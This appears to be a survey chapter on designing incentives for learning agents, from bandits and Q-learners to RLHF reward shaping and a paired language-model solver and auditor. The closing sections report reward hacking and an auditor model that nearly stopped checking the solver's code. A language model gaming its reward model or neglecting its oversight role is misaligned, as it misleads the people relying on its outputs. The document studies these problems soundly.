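A principal can learn what an agent believes, but the agent's beliefs may also change. A child who has never walked home by the road may expect it to be worse than it is, and will find out only by trying it. If the agent learns from experience, a payment can correct its beliefs by getting it to try something it underrates, which payments never did for a perfect planner. The principal can stop this payment once the agent knows better, whereas a payment that compensates the agent for what it gives up has to continue for as long as the principal wants the behaviour.

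### Paying for motivation and paying for experience

Suppose an agent chooses each round between its usual action, which it correctly values at 1, and the principal's target, which it initially values at 0.4. The target is actually worth 1.5. The agent estimates the target's value by averaging its initial 0.4 with every reward it has received from the target so far.

In the first round the principal pays 0.6, which is just enough if the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. The agent gets 1.5 from the target and raises its estimate to 0.95, so a payment of 0.05 is enough in the second round. After that its estimate is about 1.13, and it chooses the target without payment. If the target is worth 0.4, as the agent first estimated, the principal has to pay 0.6 every round.

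| True value of the target | Payments | Total over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6, then 0.05, then nothing | 0.65 |
| 1.1 | Six payments, falling from 0.6 to 0.02 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | Fall from 0.6 towards 0.1 but never stop | 3.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 every round | 12 |

When the true value is 0.9, the principal must pay 0.1 + 0.5/(n + 1) after n tries. The 0.1 compensates the agent for a real loss, and the rest, which shrinks as the agent learns, makes up for its mistaken belief.

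The compensating payment is the permanent part because it depends on the agent's true rewards, so experience can't reduce it. The child in the school example prefers the park even when it knows everything, so it won't take the road without payment, however much it practices. Temporary payments are enough only when the target is already in the agent's interest.

Kung (2011), in *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents*, gives the example of recycling. Someone new to it finds sorting bottles too much trouble, but sorting gets easier with practice, so a small payment per bottle may eventually become unnecessary. Both the real value of the action and the agent's opinion of it change here, and Kung's model allows for both changes.

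Paying for experience is risky if rewards are random. Suppose the target yields 0 or 3 with equal probability, which still averages 1.5. If the first try yields 0, the agent's estimate falls to 0.2, and the principal must pay 0.8 for a second try. If the principal stops there, the agent's estimate is further from the true average than it was before the first try.

The calculation also assumes that the agent leaves the payment out of its estimate of the action's value. Kung states this assumption explicitly, along with the familiar one that the agent doesn't hold out for better offers. Agents that include past payments in an action's value, like the learners later in this section, behave very differently.

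### A budget that renews every round

The principal in the example knew the agent's estimates and the target's true value. Chen, Kung and colleagues (2011), in a paper also called *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents*, study a principal that knows neither and sees only which action the agent takes. In their model, the agent picks the action whose current value plus bonus is highest. An action's value can change in any way, but only when the agent takes that action. This is a form of the multi-armed bandit problem, the standard model of a gambler who learns about several slot machines by playing them.

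Suppose the principal can spend up to B in each round and can't save what it doesn't spend. Chen and colleagues prove that the principal should offer B for the target action in every round and nothing for any other action. No other scheme gets the agent to take the target action sooner, or more often in a given number of rounds, even if the principal knows in advance how every value will change.

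Kung illustrates this with a shopper, Alice, who buys one box of cereal at a time. The maker of Choco Flakes can offer her a coupon worth 1 each time. The table shows how much Alice values each cereal, depending on how many boxes of it she has already eaten.

| Boxes already eaten | Choco Flakes | Apple Loops | Berry Bites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| One | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Two | 5 | 3 | 4 |
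| Three | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Four | 6 | 10 | 1 |

Without coupons, Alice buys Berry Bites once, then Apple Loops three times, and by then she likes Apple Loops too much to buy anything else. If she gets a coupon for Choco Flakes on every trip, her first three purchases are the same. But on the fourth trip, Apple Loops is worth 3 to her and Choco Flakes is worth 2.5 plus the coupon, so she buys Choco Flakes and never buys Apple Loops again.

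The company can't speed this up by encouraging Alice to buy the rival cereals and be disappointed sooner. She will try Choco Flakes only when both rivals are worth 3.5 or less to her, which takes one box of Berry Bites and two of Apple Loops. She buys those boxes anyway, because one of the rivals is her favourite until both drop to that level. A coupon for a rival could change the order of these purchases or add an unnecessary one, and an extra box of Apple Loops on the fourth trip would have lost the company her business for good.

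The rule is optimal only because unspent money is worth nothing to the principal. In the earlier example, a principal with 1 to spend per round would pay 20 over 20 rounds for behaviour it could have bought for 0.65. The guarantee also fails if the agent sometimes picks an action at random.

### A budget that has to last

If the principal has a single budget for all rounds, it can still offer the whole amount for the target until the agent first chooses the target, since the principal pays nothing before then. Getting the agent to choose the target as often as possible is much harder. Chen and colleagues prove that no rule guarantees any fixed fraction of what a fully informed principal could achieve, even if the principal randomises and can see the agent's current values.

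Timing the incentive is difficult because waiting may reduce the amount needed to induce the target action, or may lose the chance to induce it. Suppose the target action is always worth 0 to the agent and the principal has a budget of 1. The other action is worth 1 at first, and its value drops to a hundredth of what it was each time the agent takes it. At some point that the principal can't foresee, the value jumps permanently to 2, which exceeds the principal's budget.

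A principal who spends everything at the start gets the target once. If it waits for the value to drop once, it can get the target 100 times, and if it waits for a second drop, 10,000 times. But if the jump comes before the drop it is waiting for, it gets nothing. To guarantee more than a tenth of the best possible result, it would have to spend, on average, at least a hundredth of its budget at every stage, because any stage could be the last affordable one, and with more than a hundred stages it would run out of money.

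A principal who knows how the agent's values will change can solve the problem efficiently. Suppose there are ten rounds and a budget of 2, and the target action is always worth 1 to the agent. The other action is worth 3 at first, 2 after the agent has taken it once, 1.2 after twice, and 4 after three or more times. The budget covers one round of the target action if the principal pays immediately, and two if it waits until the agent has taken the other action once. The principal should wait until the agent has taken the other action twice, then pay 0.2 in each of the remaining eight rounds, for a total of 1.6.

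Chen and colleagues' general method works in the same way. For each number of times the principal might want the agent to choose the target, it calculates how many rounds it can spare and simulates the agent's other choices over those rounds. It finds the point where the agent's best alternative is worth least, waits until then, and from then on pays only the difference in value between that alternative and the target. It then searches for the highest number the budget allows.

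Partial knowledge also helps. In Kung's example, a diner chooses twice between an old restaurant, always worth 1, and a new one, where each meal is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The diner has already had one free meal at the new restaurant and judges it by the average value of all meals there. The owner has 1 in total to spend on discounts over both visits and can't see how much the diner enjoyed the food.

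If the diner refuses the first offer, the owner still has the full 1 to offer the second time, which is certain to work. So the owner gets at least one visit and needs to maximise the probability of getting both. An even split gives a 50% chance of the first visit and, if it happens, a 75% chance of the second. Offering 4/9 first lowers the chance of the first visit to 44% but raises the chance of the second to 87.5%. This is the best split, averaging 1.39 visits compared with 1.375 for the even split.

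The smaller offer works better partly because the owner learns more from it. A diner who accepts 4/9 must have valued the free meal at 5/9 or more. The owner also has more money left for the next offer. In a version with three visits, Kung's simulations suggest starting with about 0.37, then offering 0.27 if the diner came and 0.54 if not. The owner always needs the discounts, though, because the new restaurant is never better than the old one.

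### Teaching a sequence of choices

In the bandit model, every action is available in every round, but a child on its way home can learn about leaving the park only when it is in the park. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020) studies how many steps a teacher needs to teach such a learner a target policy through rewards and punishments.

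A Q-learner keeps a table with an estimate of Q for every action in every state. After taking action a in state s, receiving a total reward r and arriving in s′, it changes one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (the highest Q in s′)]

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. Otherwise, the update is the usual recursion for Q, with one observed move in place of an average over possible moves.

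Suppose the child is a Q-learner with α = ½ and already has the correct values in the park, 4 for staying and 3 for leaving. Promising it money has no effect, because it learns only from rewards it has received. If it always takes the action with the highest Q-value, it will stay, and its parents will never be able to reward it for leaving.

However, they can fine the child for staying. A fine of 2.2 lowers its estimate for staying to ½·4 + ½·(2 − 2.2 + ½·4) = 2.9, and the child leaves. If it never experiments, it keeps leaving after this single fine, because it never finds out that the fines have stopped. If it experiments by staying once more, its estimate for staying rises to 3.2 and it goes back to staying.

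A bonus wears off even faster. Suppose the child leaves by chance and gets a bonus of 2.2. Its estimate for leaving rises to 4.1, so it leaves again. This time it gets no bonus, the estimate falls to 3.55, and the child goes back to staying. To keep the child leaving, the parents would have to keep paying, in the long run at least 1 each time, as they would for a perfect planner.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by ending the learning phase as soon as the learner's policy matches the target. This works for an engineer who trains a machine and then freezes it, but not for a parent, whose child keeps learning after the rewards stop.

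The table compares four teachers with different amounts of control. It gives the number of steps in the hardest case, up to a constant factor for levels 3 and 4. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and H the number of steps before the learner returns to the start. D is the number of steps on the shortest route to the most remote state. q is the probability that the learner tries something other than its favourite action, and p is the smallest probability of any possible move.

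| Level | What the teacher controls | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewards, states and the learner's actions | S |
| 2 | Rewards and states | S(A − 1) |
| 3 | Rewards, and which of the possible next states occurs | SAH × (1/(1 − q))^D |
| 4 | Rewards only | SAH × (1/(p(1 − q)))^D |

At level 1, the teacher puts the learner in each state once, makes it take the target action and rewards it generously. At level 2, the learner chooses its own actions. If it ranks the target action last, the teacher has to punish each of the other A − 1 actions before the learner will choose the target. With 20 states and four actions, teaching therefore takes 20 steps at level 1, and 60 at level 2 if the learner ranks the target last in every state.

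From level 3 onward, the learner has to walk to each state before it can learn anything there. In the hardest case, the route is a corridor of D steps where one wrong move ends the attempt. With D = 10 and q = 0.1, the learner gets through about 35% of the time. If each correct step also succeeds only half the time, the learner reaches the end about once in 2,900 attempts under a level 4 teacher. A level 3 teacher can keep the rate at about 35% by making every correct step succeed.

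Exploration makes the learner harder to teach. A learner without a teacher usually has to explore, but a teacher can use punishments to send it wherever it needs to go, so exploring only takes it off that route.

The teacher may also have to teach behaviour it doesn't want. The sister's policy includes leaving the park at once, so to teach the whole policy, the parents must first get the child to go to the park. They then teach the child to leave, and only after that to take the road from School. Zhang and colleagues' method orders its lessons this way, keeping each route in place until the teacher has taught everything at its far end.

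Like the principal in policy teaching, the level 4 teacher can change only rewards. But this teacher can see the learner's whole table of estimates and give rewards and punishments of any size at no cost. The results measure how many steps teaching takes, not how much the incentives would cost. Zhang and colleagues leave open the case where rewards are limited in size.

### When showing the agent an expert saves money

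A teacher can also demonstrate the target, which Zhang and colleagues find needs the fewest steps. If every state is reasonably easy to reach, a teacher using rewards needs on the order of SAH steps. A learner without a teacher needs about H³SA/δ² steps to come within δ of the best policy, and one that copies demonstrations needs about SH²/δ. This last bound does not depend on the number of actions, A, because the learner sees the right action without having to try the wrong ones.

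This ranking assumes that the learner wants to copy the teacher. A self-interested agent uses a demonstration only as information, so demonstrations can replace payments for experience but not payments for motivation. In the first example, suppose the agent watches someone get 1.5 from the target and counts this as its own experience. After one demonstration, its estimate is 0.95 and the principal has to pay only 0.05. After two, the principal pays nothing. The demonstrations are therefore worth up to 0.65 to the principal, and if an expert charges more than that, paying the agent to experiment is cheaper.

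When the target is worth 0.4, demonstrations do not reduce the cost of incentives for an agent that already believes this, and they increase it for an agent that overrates the target. For example, an agent that values the target at 0.9 will try it for an incentive of 0.1, but after watching someone get 0.4 it will want 0.35.

The agent must also have reason to think its own rewards would be like the expert's. The older sister enjoys the road, but her brother can infer little from that about whether he would. He can still learn from her where the road leads and how long it takes, as Price and Boutilier's learners did from their mentors. If he wrongly believed the road was a dead end, learning this from her would save his parents whatever they would have paid him to find out.

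Chen and colleagues describe work by Stone and Kraus in which a teacher and a learner take turns acting to maximise their combined reward. Even with this shared goal, the teacher should never demonstrate the worst action, because the learner will find out without help that it is bad.

### Agents that go by past totals

Some learners judge an action by what it would have earned over the whole history, including payments. Regret measures their performance as the difference per round between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by always taking the single best action. An agent whose regret shrinks to zero over time is a no-regret learner.

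*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a standard method called exponential weights. The agent multiplies an action's weight by a fixed factor for each unit of payoff the action would have earned, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent's regret after 1,200 rounds is at most about 0.06 per round. Exponential weights is a "mean-based" method, which means it almost never picks an action whose total payoff would have been well below the best action's.

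Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild conditions, a principal facing a no-regret learner can always do about as well as it would against a perfect planner. The principal makes the same offer every round, with a small margin, and the agent gradually settles on the best response. The agent doesn't have to believe a promise, because it responds to past payments.

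The principal can sometimes do better against a mean-based learner. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with hidden effort, where the principal sees only whether a project succeeds and values success at 1.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 |

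If the principal always makes the same offer, it does best by paying either 1/3 for success, which gets some effort, or 2/3, which gets full effort. Either offer leaves the principal with 1/3 per round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds.

Now suppose the principal pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing after that. While it is paid, the agent makes full effort, and the principal earns about 200. By the end of those rounds, full effort and some effort each have a total of about 100 in the agent's records. Once payment stops, each round of full effort would subtract 1/2 from its total, and each round of some effort would subtract 1/6. Some effort then has the higher total, which stays above zero for the remaining 600 rounds. The agent therefore keeps making some effort without pay, and the principal earns another 300. In all, the principal gets 500 instead of 400, and the agent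 gets about 0.

A mean-based learner keeps working after the pay stops because the earlier payments still count in favour of working, whereas a perfect planner would stop at once. Guruganesh and colleagues call this kind of scheme a free-fall contract. They prove that when the principal pays the agent a share of the reward, the best plan against a mean-based learner always has this form, and that a computer can find it efficiently. In some problems both sides do better than under the best fixed contract, and there is no limit to how much better.

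The principal has to know when the relationship will end. If the example continued to round 2,400, the total for some effort would fall below zero after round 1,200 and the agent would stop working. The principal would still have only 500, compared with 800 from a fixed contract. Guruganesh and colleagues show that the more uncertain the end date, the smaller the advantage the principal can guarantee.

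This example also depends on hidden effort. A principal that can see and pay for actions can't profit from the agent's memory when each round is a single choice. A no-regret learner earns at least as much as its favourite action would have earned it, apart from a vanishing amount. The payments must therefore at least cover what the agent gives up, and compensating it each round costs no more than that. Suppose an agent values its usual action at 1 and the target at 0.4. The principal could pay 1.2 for ten rounds and then nothing for ten, and the agent would take the target throughout. But the total is 12, the same as paying 0.6 in each of the twenty rounds.

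### Learning rules that prevent exploitation

An agent can protect itself by reviewing its past in more detail. For each action, it checks whether a different action would have been better in the rounds where it took that one. Its swap regret is the amount it could have gained from these replacements.

In the free-fall example, the agent's ordinary regret is about zero, because no single action would have earned more than 0 over all 1,200 rounds. Its swap regret is at least 100, or 1/12 per round, because it would have earned 100 more by doing nothing in the rounds when it made some effort. An agent that noticed this would have stopped working soon after the payments stopped.

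Deng and colleagues prove that a principal can't earn more in the long run from a no-swap-regret learner than from a perfect planner. The same holds for any no-regret learner with only two actions, because no-regret learning then rules out swap regret. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) concludes that the principal's best long-run strategy against a no-swap-regret learner is to make the same offer every round, the one it would make to a perfect planner. An agent with any no-regret method can get this protection by converting it into a no-swap-regret method, as Blum and Mansour showed.

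Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, show how close the principal gets to the perfect-planner result while the agent is still learning. If the agent's average swap regret is δ, the principal can gain at most an amount proportional to δ relative to that result, but may lose an amount proportional to √δ. With δ = 0.01, these are 0.01 and 0.1 times constants that depend on the problem. The loss can be larger because an average regret of 0.01 allows the agent to take an action that is worse for it by 0.1 in a tenth of the rounds, and the principal may lose everything it hoped for in each of those rounds.

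The constants can also be large. In a game Hartline describes, one option is in effect worth 1 to the principal and nothing to the agent, and the other is worth 0.01 to the agent and nothing to the principal. An average regret of 0.001 allows the agent to choose the principal's option in a tenth of the rounds. Long-run protection may therefore take a very long time to begin.

Two kinds of problem need stronger protection than no-swap-regret learning. In the first, the agent has private information, and Lin and Chen note that a principal can sometimes exploit even a no-swap-regret learner. Known rewards remove this worry. The second kind, games with several moves, is more relevant to the walk home. According to Hartline, 2025 work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues shows that no-swap-regret learning is not enough in these games. The child could get round this by treating each complete policy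 as a single action, but a large environment has far too many policies to track.

A mean-based learner is also slow to switch actions. Suppose an agent has taken its usual action, worth 1, for 1,000 rounds, and has recorded that the target action would have earned it 0.4 each time. The target's total reward is now 600 lower. A bonus of 0.7 per round raises the target's reward to 1.1, so a perfect planner would switch at once. But the bonus closes the learner's gap by only 0.1 per round, so the learner needs 6,000 rounds to switch.

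This inertia especially slows a principal who doesn't know the agent's rewards and has to experiment. Each new offer must run long enough to outweigh everything before it, so each experiment takes longer than the last. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) proves that in some games, finding the best offer takes exponentially many rounds against a mean-based learner, but not against a no-swap-regret learner, whose learning rule also protects it from exploitation.

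In larger environments with several learning agents, the evidence comes from experiments. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method that accounts for how incentives will change what the agents learn. On simple test problems, it led selfish agents to near-optimal cooperation and did much better than methods that ignored learning. In a simulated economy, it also found tax policies that balanced productivity and equality better.

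## Agents that choose imperfectly, and language models

Even an agent with nothing left to learn may not always take its best action. A child who prefers the park will sometimes take the road, and more often if the two seem almost equally good. People often choose this way, and language models do so by design, because they usually write by picking each word or word fragment at random according to its probability.

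### The logit rule

The standard model of such an agent is the logit rule, which Thoma and colleagues used to smooth the principal's problem. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability

π(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)/β) ÷ (the sum of e^(Q/β) over all actions in s)

The temperature β sets how often the agent errs. At very high temperatures, it picks at random. The rule describes an agent that misjudges each action's value by a random amount and then picks the one that looks best.

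At School, the child values the park at 2 and the road at 0. With a temperature of 1, the child takes the road with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. The table shows what happens when the parents pay the child to take the road, assuming that a child who goes to the park stays there.

| Payment for the road | Chance of taking it | Expected payment | Value to the parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0 | −0.76 |
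| 1 | 27% | 0.27 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 4.2 | 90% | 3.78 | 0.80 |
| 6.6 | 99% | 6.53 | 0.98 |

A payment of 2 is enough for a perfect planner that breaks ties in the parents' favour, but with that payment this child takes the road only half the time. Raising the probability from 90% to 99% takes an extra 2.4, and each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes about 2.3 more. No payment reaches 100%, so if the older sister always takes the road, the parents can bring the younger child's policy as close to hers as they can afford, but they can't make it identical.

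Fines are also no longer free. A fine of 4.2 for going to the park has the same effect on the child's choice as a payment of 4.2 for taking the road, but the child now incurs the fine one day in ten.

In return, the principal's value changes smoothly instead of jumping. The parents' value net of payments rises from −0.76 with no payment to −0.72 with a payment of about 0.7, then falls as the payment grows further. A gradient method that starts from zero payment will find that peak.

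The principal now has to know the temperature as well as the rewards. If the temperature were 0.5 instead of 1, the child would take the road 2% of the time without payment and 99% of the time with a payment of 4.2.

### Moving people to a target policy

Wu, Li and Luo (2019), in *Transforming Policy via Reward Advancement*, worked out every set of added rewards that moves a logit agent to a given target policy π. Let Q(s, a) be what the agent gets, under its own rewards, if it takes action a and then follows π. With a temperature of 1, the incentives must add this amount to the value of each action:

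ΔQ(s, a) = ln π(a | s) − Q(s, a) + f(s)

The formula replaces the agent's own preferences with the logarithms of the target probabilities. The function f can be anything, because it adds the same amount to every action in a state. This is the same potential-based shaping that left a perfect planner's behaviour unchanged. For a child to take the road 90% of the time, the incentive for the road must be ln(0.9/0.1) + 2 = 4.2 higher than for the park, as in the table.

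A target that never takes some action would require the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, so no finite reward makes a logit agent play rock every time. The agent will play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability if the three are worth the same to it. A perfect planner can be given a reward that makes it strictly prefer to play rock every time, but no reward makes it strictly prefer to mix the three equally.

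In one example, an agent has two actions worth 3 each and takes each half the time. To move it to 73% and 27%, the principal can pay 1 for the first action, at an expected cost of 0.73, or fine it 1 for the second and collect an expected 0.27. By lowering f further, equally for both actions, the principal could collect any amount, since the agent can't leave. Wu, Li and Luo therefore set a minimum on what the incentives add to each action. If that minimum is zero, paying 1 for the first action is the cheapest design.

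They tested the logit rule on six months of passenger records from public transport in Shenzhen, during which a new underground line opened. They estimated passengers' rewards from earlier trips, calculated how much the line added to those rewards and predicted the new choices. The predictions were close to what passengers did. This is good evidence that people respond to a change in rewards roughly as the rule predicts. It's weaker evidence for the design method, because the researchers did not choose the change to reach a target.

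A principal who doesn't know how the agent errs can't use the formula. In *Optimal Robust Subsidy Policies for Irrational Agent in Principal-Agent MDPs*, Hu and Tao (2026) instead look for subsidies that serve the principal well even if the agent doesn't follow its best policy after receiving them.

### People who look only a little way ahead

Logit errors are random, but people also err in predictable directions. In *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, Yu and Ho (2022) model two such biases by changing the weight an agent gives to a reward t steps away. A short-sighted agent discounts rewards as usual up to some horizon and ignores any beyond it. A present-biased agent uses the weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first, then more slowly. With k = 1 and t in days, this agent prefers 11 dollars in 101 days to 10 dollars in 100 days, but prefers 10 dollars today to 11 tomorrow.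 It can therefore plan to wait for the larger reward, then take the smaller one once it is available immediately.

Suppose the child in the park considers only the reward for the current step. That reward is 2 whether the child stays or leaves, so it is indifferent. A bonus at Home has no effect, however large, because it arrives a step too late, but even the smallest payment for the act of leaving would work. Parents who assumed the child planned perfectly might promise the useless bonus at Home. Yu and Ho prove that a principal who ignores short-sightedness in this way can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the reward it could have had.

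In the paper, the principal can change the rewards in advance or "nudge" the agent with a payment offered at the moment of choice. Finding the best change in advance is NP-hard, so the paper uses a gradient method on a logit version of the biased agent. The cost of a nudge is calculated like that of a compensating payment, but with the agent's biased values in place of its true ones. If the budget limits average spending, a linear program finds the best plan, as it does for a perfect planner.

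Yu and Ho tested both instruments on 300 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker played six games on a grid of 100 squares and earned a bonus for the points collected. The principal wanted the same points, so a perfect planner would have needed no help. Yu and Ho showed the workers only the rewards within one, two or three squares to make them short-sighted.

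| | No intervention | Changed rewards | Nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in points | – | 142.9 | 119.2 |
| Average cost in points | – | 73.7 | 50.3 |
| Moves that match the short-sighted model | 53.8% | 54.2% | 68.7% |
| Moves that match a perfect planner | 33.2% | 36.9% | 45.9% |

The incentives earned about twice what they cost, even though nearly half of the moves in the first two groups didn't match the model used to design the incentives. A design apparently doesn't need a very accurate model of the agent to be useful.

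But the workers lacked information more than foresight, and could have planned further ahead if the screen had shown them more. A worker can also infer from a message offering a bonus for moving left that something good lies in that direction, and Yu and Ho suggest that this is why nudged workers followed the model more closely. Some of the gain may therefore have come from advice, which a principal could give without paying. People who can see the whole grid and still don't plan ahead might respond less.

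### A language model as a logit agent

A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. To align a model with people's preferences, developers commonly fit a reward model r to those preferences and then train the language model to maximise

(expected r) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the same model before this training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses the new model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the model moves away from the reference. The penalty keeps the model fluent while it pursues reward. For each response y, the best policy is

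π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

This is the logit rule again. The model behaves like a logit agent with temperature β whose own reward for a response y is β × log π_ref(y), and r is the incentive added to that reward. Unlike a parent, the designer knows the agent's "own rewards" exactly, because it can compute the reference model's probabilities.

If an expert supplies a target π, the designer can solve the formula for the reward:

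r(y) = β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant

The constant can differ between prompts. Suppose the reference model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the expert gives each half the time. With β = 1, the reward for the neutral answer must be ln 9 (about 2.2) higher than the reward for the slanted one. To match an expert who is always neutral, the difference would have to be infinite. If the reference model would never give some response, no reward can produce it.

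Without the constant, the expected reward under the target is β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). This equals the penalty in the model's objective for moving away from the reference, so it corresponds to the loss V* − V^π that a principal has to offset for a perfect planner. For the even split, the expected reward is 0.51.

However, a designer with an expert rarely needs this reward. If it has enough of the expert's responses, it can train the model to imitate them, which a parent can't do with a child. The choice of reward matters more when the designer has an objective but no expert.

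### Choosing the reward from the designer's objective

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that using the objective itself as the reward can be a mistake. In their example, a user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and the reference model again gives them 90% and 10% of the time. If the designer uses these values as rewards, with β = 1, the model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time and the user gets 1.23 on average. With rewards of 0 and 3, the share rises to 69% and the average to 1.69. Exaggerating the difference helps because the reward has to counteract the reference model's tendency to give the slanted answer as well as reflect the user's preference.

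Under this formula, larger rewards would help even more, but in practice a model that moves too far from its reference may produce incoherent text. It may also produce responses that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, which is called reward hacking. Wang and colleagues therefore limit every reward to between 0 and a cap B, and treat the choice of rewards as a Stackelberg game in which the model responds according to the formula.

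Slightly raising the reward for one response makes it more likely and all the others proportionally less likely. This helps the user only if the response is worth more than the model's current average. So the designer should give B to every response worth more than the average and 0 to every response worth less, where the average is calculated under these same rewards.

To see how the cap matters, suppose the user values three responses at 1, 2 and 3, the reference model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and β is 1.

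| Cap | Best rewards for the three responses | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 2.08 |

With a cap of 1, the middle response is better than the average, so the designer should promote it. With a cap of 2, promoting the best response alone raises the average above 2, and promoting the middle one too would only take probability away from the best.

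To find the threshold for a real prompt, the designer samples responses from the reference model, scores them and solves for the average numerically. Wang and colleagues replace the sharp step at the threshold with a smooth curve, because otherwise a tiny difference in score could change the reward from 0 to B. They tested the smoothed reward on methods that steer a trained model while it writes. One of these, ARGS, uses the reward model to score the ten most likely next tokens (words or word fragments) at every step. The table gives average scores from the reward model. HH-RLHF is a set of prompts for testing whether assistants are helpful and harmless, and SHP consists of questions from Reddit.

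| Language model and prompts | No steering | ARGS | ARGS with the better of two simple rescalings | ARGS with threshold shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| Llama3-8B, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.29 |

The other method, controlled decoding, trains a separate network to predict the reward of the finished response. With Qwen, threshold shaping raised its score from 3.09 to 3.23 on HH-RLHF and from 3.10 to 3.37 on SHP. With Llama, controlled decoding failed even without shaping.

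GPT-4 rated the shaped responses at least as good as those of the unshaped methods in 67% of comparisons. This figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%. The evidence for a cap is clearer. When the researchers increased the strength of unshaped ARGS, the reward model's scores rose, but GPT-4 rated the responses at least as good as unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. A cap of 2 per token prevented this.

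The theory assumes that the designer knows the user's values, the reference probabilities and the temperature, and that the model follows the formula exactly. A designer who writes the steering program can easily set the temperature and make the model follow the formula. In the experiments, though, the program always picked the token with the highest combined score instead of drawing one at random, so the proof of optimality doesn't strictly apply.

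The user's values are much less certain. Wang and colleagues used two reward models, both trained on human preferences, to rank ten responses to each of 300 prompts. Their rankings differed on 40% of response pairs, and the same response came first for only 20% of prompts. When one model steered the writing and the other scored it, shaping improved the score only from −4.58 to −4.52.

### Rewards for a solver and an auditor

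In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) choose rewards for two language models at once, a solver and an auditor. The solver writes a program or abstains. If it writes one, the auditor either abstains or proposes a test that the program should fail. The principal attaches a value to each outcome, and the rewards used in training can be quite different from these values.

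| Outcome | Value to the principal |
|---|---|
| Correct program, not flagged | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, caught | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, missed | −1.0 |

A simple model shows why harsher penalties for the solver may not help. Suppose the solver gains 1 from giving a bad answer and loses 4 if the auditor checks it. The solver is then indifferent between good and bad answers when the auditor checks a quarter of the time. Doubling the penalty to 8 lowers that rate to an eighth but doesn't change the share of good answers, which depends on the auditor's rewards. Researchers who study inspection games, in which an inspector decides whether to check on a possible offender, call this the paradox of penalties. If the auditor gets 1 for a catch, loses 1 for a false alarm and loses 0.2 per check, it is indifferent about checking when 40% of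 answers are good. Raising the reward for a catch to 3 raises that share to 70%.

Learning models need not settle at this balance, and nobody knows how large a real solver's gain from a bad answer is. Agarwal and colleagues therefore choose rewards by trial. They wrote eight reward profiles, some harsher on the solver and some more generous to the auditor, and repeated these steps 80 times:

1. A controller picks one of the eight profiles.
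2. The solver trains for 75 steps under that profile, and then the auditor does the same.
3. The researchers measure the principal's value on tasks kept out of training.
4. The controller updates its estimate for the profile, giving less weight to old results.

The controller uses Thompson sampling, a method that usually picks the profile with the best estimate but sometimes tries profiles whose estimates are uncertain. Both models began as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The baselines were a solver trained alone, a pair trained on 0-or-1 rewards, and a pair trained throughout on the default of the eight profiles.

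At the start, 62% of the solver's responses to the held-out tasks were wrong programs. With the controller, this fell to 29%, while all three baselines ended at about 60%. Much of the fall came from the solver abstaining, mostly on tasks it would have failed. When it had to answer every task, it failed on 86% of those it would otherwise have skipped, compared with 58% of all tasks.

The default pair failed in the way the simple model suggests. As its solver improved, correct programs became common, and the auditor lost its incentive to look for errors. Partway through training, it abstained 99.7% of the time.

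On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the controller's solver gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the pair on 0-or-1 rewards. But the principal's value was lower than for that pair, because the solver abstained too often. This is partly due to the table of values, which gives a caught error 0.5 and an abstention only 0.1, even though Agarwal and colleagues say that abstaining should be better than a wrong attempt. If the auditor catches more than 73% of errors, the principal is better off with a wrong program than with an abstention.

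The controller may also not have succeeded by finding good rewards. Its final estimates for the eight profiles ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and it used them almost equally, between eight and eleven times each. The default profile, which failed when used throughout, ranked third. Perhaps the variety helped by preventing either model from getting stuck in bad behavior. The experiment had no baseline that rotated the profiles at random, which would have tested this, and each method had only one training run.

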